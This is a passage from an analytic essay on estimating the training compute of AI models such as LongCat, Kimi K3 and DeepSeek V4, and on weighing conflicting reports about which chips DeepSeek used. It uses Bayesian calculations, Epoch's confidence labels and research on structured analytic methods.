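|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3.2 | 76% | 0.07 | 7% |
| Careful | 1.06 | 51% | 0.5 | 33% |

Meituan's engineers routinely do this kind of arithmetic, so a false account from them would probably resemble the second row. The check is good at exposing impossible claims, but passing it is weak evidence that a claim is true when one party wrote the whole account.

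A detailed account is somewhat more believable than a bare number because it gives experts more opportunities to spot errors. Meituan's complaint about memory is also slightly against its interest. Cunningham sees further support in the model's design, which includes a table of 135 billion parameters for common word patterns. The table replaces some calculation with memory lookups, which would suit slow chips. But Nugraha notes that Meituan took this feature from an earlier model, LongCat-Flash-Lite, and a design that needs more memory is an odd response to a memory shortage.

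Cunningham calls the account "technically feasible and internally consistent", which is about as much as the arithmetic supports. The article's conclusion that LongCat "shows" Chinese clusters can complete very large pre-training runs is stronger, and follows only if Meituan's account is true. It probably is, because it is detailed and an exposed lie would be embarrassing, but the calculation doesn't establish that.

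Tabbit makes a clearer mistake. It notes that the same team published the launch post and the model card on the same day, but still concludes that their details "mutually corroborate each other". Because both documents come from the same source, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### The token count borrowed for Kimi K3

An analyst who lacks a figure for one model often borrows it from another. Cunningham does this for Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Moonshot hasn't published the number of training tokens, so Cunningham uses LongCat's 35 trillion as a working assumption:

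6 × 104 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 35 × 10<sup>12</sup> = 2.18 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

The article gives 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is 10% higher. Cunningham may have allowed for work that the formula leaves out, or used about 38.5 trillion tokens. But the article describes K3's compute as "slightly more than twice" LongCat's, which fits 2.18 better than 2.4, so the higher figure may be a mistake.

The borrowed token count matters much more than the 10%. If Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, the estimate would be 9.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and with 60 trillion it would be 3.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. We can still be fairly confident that K3's pre-training stayed below California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because passing it would take more than 160 trillion tokens, over four times what Meituan reported for LongCat. It probably passed the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which would take just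 16 trillion tokens, but this is less certain.

Cunningham's estimate that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could train a model like K3 in about 49 days has the same weakness, because training on half as many tokens would take about half as long. The comparison with LongCat is no more informative. Both estimates use the same token count, so the comparison reflects only the ratio of active parameters, 104 to 48.

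If someone copied both estimates into a tracker without the note about the assumption, readers might conclude that two Chinese companies had each chosen to train on 35 trillion tokens, when only Meituan has reported that number. If Meituan's figure were wrong, the estimate for K3 would lose its basis too.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes too little for either formula, Epoch estimates training compute from benchmark scores in five steps.

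1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known training compute.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates scores to compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the new model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Check that the estimates stay reasonable when some of the scores are left out.
5. Combine the result with any information about the developer's chips or budget.

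Suppose that the curve for one benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−2(*x* − 25)</sup>)

where *x* is the base-10 logarithm of the training compute. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would score 12%, one with 10<sup>25</sup> would score 50%, and one with 10<sup>26</sup> would score 88%. If Larkmoor's new model scores 70%, the estimate is 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

If the model scored 72% instead, the estimate would rise by only 12%. But raising the score from 95% to 97% would raise the estimate by 84%, from 3.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> to 5.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, because the curve is nearly flat at the top. A benchmark on which the best models score close to 100% is therefore a poor guide to their compute.

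Larkmoor may also have achieved a high score by finding a better training method or by training its model on answers from a stronger one. The curve would then overestimate the compute used. To limit this problem, Epoch suggests using reference models that turn compute into performance about as efficiently as the new one. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

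These estimates become circular if a researcher uses them to study how compute affects capability. Suppose a chart shows 20 models with reported compute and 20 whose compute was estimated from the curve. The second group will lie close to the curve however much compute its developers used, so the relationship will look stronger than it is. The data would also hide progress in training methods. If Larkmoor reached 70% with half the usual compute, the estimate from the curve would still be the usual amount. Epoch tells researchers to leave these models out of such studies, and its database has a field that lets them do so.

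### Epoch's confidence labels

Epoch gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each of which stands for a 90% interval. A single label covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and describes the most uncertain of the three. The last two columns of the table apply the labels to a compute estimate of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, assuming that errors in the logarithm are normally distributed.

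| Label | 90% interval | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | About 3 times either way | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 16% |
| Likely | 10 times either way | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 31% |
| Speculative | About 31 times either way | 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> to 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 37% |

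The top of the "Speculative" range is about 1,000 times the bottom. On a chart, the three estimates would appear at the same height, though Epoch AI marks speculative estimates with a small question mark.

A compute estimate can still be labelled "Confident" if only the utilisation figure is missing, because utilisation is usually between 30% and 50% and that range makes little difference to the result. Further ambiguity lowers the label to "Likely", as in Epoch's example of the medical model MedBERT. Its developers trained it on one V100 for a week but didn't report the number format, which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

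Epoch gives OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate. OpenAI didn't publish the model's size, data or hardware, so Epoch used secondhand reports to roughly estimate how long the run took and which chips it used. Epoch's figure is about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the "speculative" label means the range runs from 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> to 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The lower end is not far above the estimate for China Telecom's TeleChat3, and the upper end is about six times California's threshold.

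The labels measure how much an analyst had to assume, not whether the developer told the truth. Epoch labels a figure "Confident" if the developer reports it directly. Meituan published LongCat-2.0's parameter and token counts, so an estimate of its compute would probably get that label too, even though Meituan is the only source for the figure of 35 trillion tokens.

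## Reaching a judgement from mixed evidence

In February 2026, an American official claimed that DeepSeek had trained its next model on banned Nvidia chips. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, and several news sites then reported that it had trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Both accounts could be partly right, because DeepSeek could have used different chips for different stages of training.

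V4 is also two models. V4-Flash, the smaller one, has 13 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about a quarter as much compute as V4-Pro's. Huawei's own claim about training covers only Flash, so Flash is the better test of whether DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. There are three rival hypotheses:

- **Huawei pre-training:** DeepSeek did most of Flash's pre-training on Huawei chips.
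- **Nvidia, then Huawei:** DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on Nvidia chips and used Huawei chips for some later stages.
- **Nvidia throughout:** DeepSeek did all of the training on Nvidia chips.

### What DeepSeek published

DeepSeek said which chips it had used when it published V3, but the Reuters reporter Baptista noted that the company did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips too.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* describes a method of hiding the time that chips spend exchanging data, which DeepSeek tested on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The reported speed-ups are for inference and for the part of reinforcement learning in which the model generates its attempts. The version of the method that DeepSeek released runs on CUDA, Nvidia's software.

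DeepSeek describes giving each "SM" its own space for adding up results during the backward step of training. SM is Nvidia's name for a block of processing units in its GPUs, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote at least one version of the training code for Nvidia chips. They might have adapted it for Ascend before the final run.

DeepSeek also wanted pre-training, post-training and inference to give bit-for-bit identical results. That is hard to achieve across two makes of chip, which is slight evidence against a switch to Huawei for the later stages, though the tests on Huawei's Ascend chips are slight evidence for it.

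The available hardware makes it less likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips. Cunningham points out that DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format, FP8, that Huawei's Ascend 910C does not support natively. The newer 950 series does, but Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that its chips were still "expected to be available by the end of the year" on the day V4 launched. To pre-train on Huawei chips, DeepSeek would have needed early samples of the 950 series or a different number format.

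Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several core software libraries only on 30 September. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology in 2028 or even 2027, which implies that it did not in 2026.

DeepSeek is also willing to publicise its work with Huawei. 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1* reports that DeepSeek published its inference code for Huawei's Ascend chips, along with speed figures from its live service. If DeepSeek had pre-trained V4 on Huawei chips, it would probably have announced that as well.

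### What Huawei claimed, and what the claim became

Baptista reports that, hours after the release, Huawei said its Ascend 950 systems fully supported V4 and that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of Flash's training. Baptista quotes Huawei directly on support but only paraphrases the claim about training. Master's (2026) shorter Reuters item from the same day, *Huawei Ascend supernode to support Deepseek V4*, mentions support but not training. Chow and Chen, in their account of Huawei's livestream, describe the products as "fully adapted" for inference.

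TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists "training reference implementations" among Huawei's offerings. These are recipes that customers can use to fine-tune V4, but somebody could easily have mistaken them for a record of how DeepSeek trained it.

News outlets made the claim broader and stronger as they repeated it. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* extended it from Flash to all of V4. Fortune (2026) attributed it to DeepSeek, which would have made it much stronger evidence. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided the Nvidia supply chain entirely "by training on domestic Ascend chips". Quartz (2026) was more careful and said that the split between Huawei and Nvidia chips was not known.

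The Chinese brokerage Soochow Securities, 东吴证券 (2026), states in a chart title that Ascend chips were used in training Flash and that Pro was still being adapted for training on Chinese chips. If that is right, DeepSeek can't have pre-trained Pro on Chinese chips, because Pro was already out. The brokerage may have got this information from Huawei, so the chart doesn't count as another root source.

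### The American claims

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes a senior Trump administration official who said that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but would not say how the government knew. The model was expected as early as the following week. The official probably meant V4, which appeared two months later.

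The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips, so finding no signs would fit the accusation as well as finding some. DeepSeek then published a report full of Nvidia terms, which fits the use of Nvidia chips but not the predicted cover-up.

An earlier version of the story dates from December 2025, when Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells. ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia* cites a response that smuggling "seems far-fetched". But DeepSeek could have pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips it had bought legally, so doubts about smuggling have little bearing on the question.

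The official and The Information's sources may have had the same information, so it is safest to count them as one source. China Economic Review's *US official says DeepSeek trained AI on Nvidia’s best chip* credits Reuters, so it adds no further evidence.

### Later clues

In the leaked transcript of July 2026, Liang Wenfeng reportedly described an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these were 910Cs running at 30% of their 16-bit peak, they could have pre-trained Flash in about eight days, so the size of the fleet doesn't rule out pre-training on Huawei chips. But Liang spoke after V4's release, and the chips may have arrived too late to train it. Cunningham concludes that the fleet could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but that this doesn't establish where DeepSeek did the pre-training. His conclusion helps interpret the leak but isn't another root source.

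TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a November story in the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, based on "multiple industry sources". The story describes training V5 on Ascend as a step beyond the chips' previous role, mainly inference. That would be an odd description if DeepSeek had already pre-trained V4 on them.

The table below leaves out the Shenzhen team's post-training of V4-Pro, which took place after the release and without DeepSeek.

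| Root source | Evidence | Huawei pre-training | Nvidia, then Huawei | Nvidia throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Training code for Nvidia, inference tests on both makes, no named chips | A proud announcement, and earlier Ascend software | About what DeepSeek published | About what DeepSeek published |
| Huawei | Its chips did part of Flash's training | A larger claim | About this claim | No claim about training, unless by mistake |
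| US official and The Information's sources | Training on Blackwells | A false or misdirected accusation | A true or nearly true accusation | A true or nearly true accusation |
| Liang, if the leak is genuine | 16,000 Huawei chips | A fleet of at least this size | A fleet of about this size | A fleet only for inference |
| STAR Market Daily's sources | V5 will extend Ascend's role to training | No such description | Possible, if they ignored the later stages | A natural description |

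### Putting numbers on the evidence

The starting probabilities can come from the hardware used to train past models. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. That suggests a starting probability below 10% for Huawei pre-training. Chinese chips have improved since then, so the calculation uses 20% and gives the other two hypotheses 40% each.

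The next table shows how likely each group of evidence is under each explanation, relative to its likelihood under "Nvidia, then Huawei", which is always set to 1. A 0.5 means the evidence is half as likely. All of these weights are invented and deliberately mild.

| Root source | Huawei pre-training | Nvidia, then Huawei | Nvidia throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
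| US official and The Information's sources | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Liang's leaked remarks | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| STAR Market Daily's sources | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying each starting probability by its column gives:

Huawei pre-training: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.010

Nvidia, then Huawei: 0.40 × 1 = 0.400

Nvidia throughout: 0.40 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.040

The three results add up to 0.450. Dividing each by that total gives 2%, 89% and 9%.

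### Which conclusion survives

A careless reader might treat the articles in The Straits Times, Fortune and Tom's Hardware as three new reports about Huawei. This example assumes that each is 0.2 times as likely under "Nvidia throughout", and that the two that describe V4 simply as trained on Ascend are four times as likely under "Huawei pre-training". The reader might also count the American claim three times by adding The Information and China Economic Review separately. The table shows the effects of these mistakes and some other changes.

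| Calculation | Huawei pre-training | Nvidia, then Huawei | Nvidia throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each root group counted once | 2% | 89% | 9% |
| Retellings of Huawei's claim counted separately | 29% | 71% | Under 0.1% |
| American claim counted three times | 0.6% | 90% | 9% |
| Both mistakes together | 9% | 91% | Under 0.1% |
| Without the leak | 2% | 82% | 16% |
| Without Huawei's claim | 3% | 65% | 32% |
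| Without the leak or Huawei's claim | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Starting at 50% for Huawei pre-training | 8% | 83% | 8% |
| All the evidence at half strength | 8% | 70% | 22% |

Counting the retellings makes Huawei pre-training about 13 times as probable, although they add no new information. The two mistakes partly cancel out when the reader makes both, but only because there happened to be copies on both sides.

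The last row allows for links between the groups. For example, DeepSeek and Huawei coordinated the launch, and STAR Market Daily's sources may work for either company. The row uses the square root of each hypothesis's combined weight, which halves the strength of the evidence on the logarithmic scale.

The probability that DeepSeek pre-trained Flash on Huawei chips stays below 10% in every row except the one that counts only Huawei's retellings. So the conclusion that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips to pre-train Flash holds up well. The case is at least as strong for Pro, since Huawei claimed no part in training it.

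The conclusion that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for later stages is much weaker. It depends on one paraphrased claim from a company that sells the chips, and on a leak that may not be genuine. Without them, the calculation is consistent with both a switch from Nvidia to Huawei and the use of Nvidia chips throughout.

### Writing the result down

American intelligence agencies follow a directive on analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which ties words to ranges of probability.

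| Wording in ICD 203 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates the probability of an event from confidence, which is how good the basis for the judgement is. Someone can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and low confidence in a 90% estimate that relies on one anonymous source. The directive forbids writers to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

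For Flash, "very unlikely" is a better description of Huawei pre-training than "almost no chance". The main calculation gives 2%, but reasonable changes to it give up to 8%, and all the weights are guesses. "Likely" suits the use of Huawei chips in later stages, for the same reason. A written judgement might then read:

> It is very unlikely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Flash mainly on Huawei chips. It is likely that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some later stage of Flash's training. Confidence in the first judgement is moderate, because several root sources support it but DeepSeek has not named the chips. Confidence in the second is low, because it depends mainly on a claim by Huawei, which sells the chips. The root sources are DeepSeek's publications; Huawei's launch statement; a US official and The Information's unnamed sources, counted as one; a leaked, unauthenticated transcript of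 remarks by Liang Wenfeng; and STAR Market Daily's unnamed sources. The first judgement would change if records from a supplier or data-centre operator showed that DeepSeek was running a large Ascend cluster during Flash's pre-training.

The evidence described in the last paragraph has to come from outside DeepSeek because an announcement from the company would not be enough. DeepSeek has political and commercial reasons to claim that it can do without Nvidia. If it were ten times as likely to announce that it had pre-trained a model on Huawei chips when this was true as when it was false, an announcement would raise the probability from 2% to only about 19%. Records that were 100 times as likely to appear if the claim were true than if it were false would raise it to about 69%. An admission that DeepSeek used Blackwells would practically settle the question, since it would be against the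 company's interest.

### Do structured methods improve judgement?

The tables above are similar to analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA, but they use numbers. In ACH, the analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, then marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. The analyst favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

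*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on intelligence analysts. One group, recently trained in ACH, used it on a task that required judging probabilities. The other group had no ACH training and could approach the same task however they liked. The ACH group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate and more consistent with each other.

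*The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how 50 analysts, randomly assigned to use ACH or not, reached their answers. Analysts trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed, and the method may have increased inconsistency and error. The two papers appear to describe the same group of analysts, so they should count as one experiment.

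*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analysis* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008), an earlier study, was a little more favourable to ACH. It found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only in people without professional experience of analysis.

In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Heuer accepted that no procedure could guarantee a correct conclusion, and claimed only that ACH guaranteed an appropriate process. Its advocates add that it makes analysts consider explanations they might have missed and leaves a record that colleagues can check. An experiment can't test whether ACH makes analysts consider more explanations if it supplies the hypotheses and evidence. This defence is fair, but it rests on benefits that few experiments have measured, and agencies adopted ACH largely in the hope of better judgements.

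Likelihood ratios did no better in a later experiment. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a method that broke Bayes' theorem into steps, much like the calculation for V4. Neither method improved accuracy or helped people handle correlated evidence. So the arithmetic for V4 is useful for testing the weights, but it is no reason to trust the 2%.

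Simple statistics applied after the judgements helped much more. Mandel and his colleagues first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they followed the rules of probability, such as adding up to 100% across the hypotheses, and then averaged the adjusted probabilities across analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%.

Readers can do something similar for V4. Several people use the same list of root sources to weight the three hypotheses, without seeing each other's figures. If one person's weights are 10%, 70% and 40%, they add up to 120%, so dividing each by 1.2 gives 8%, 58% and 33%. The group then averages the corrected figures. But if the list counts Huawei's claim four times, everyone's estimate will be wrong in the same direction.
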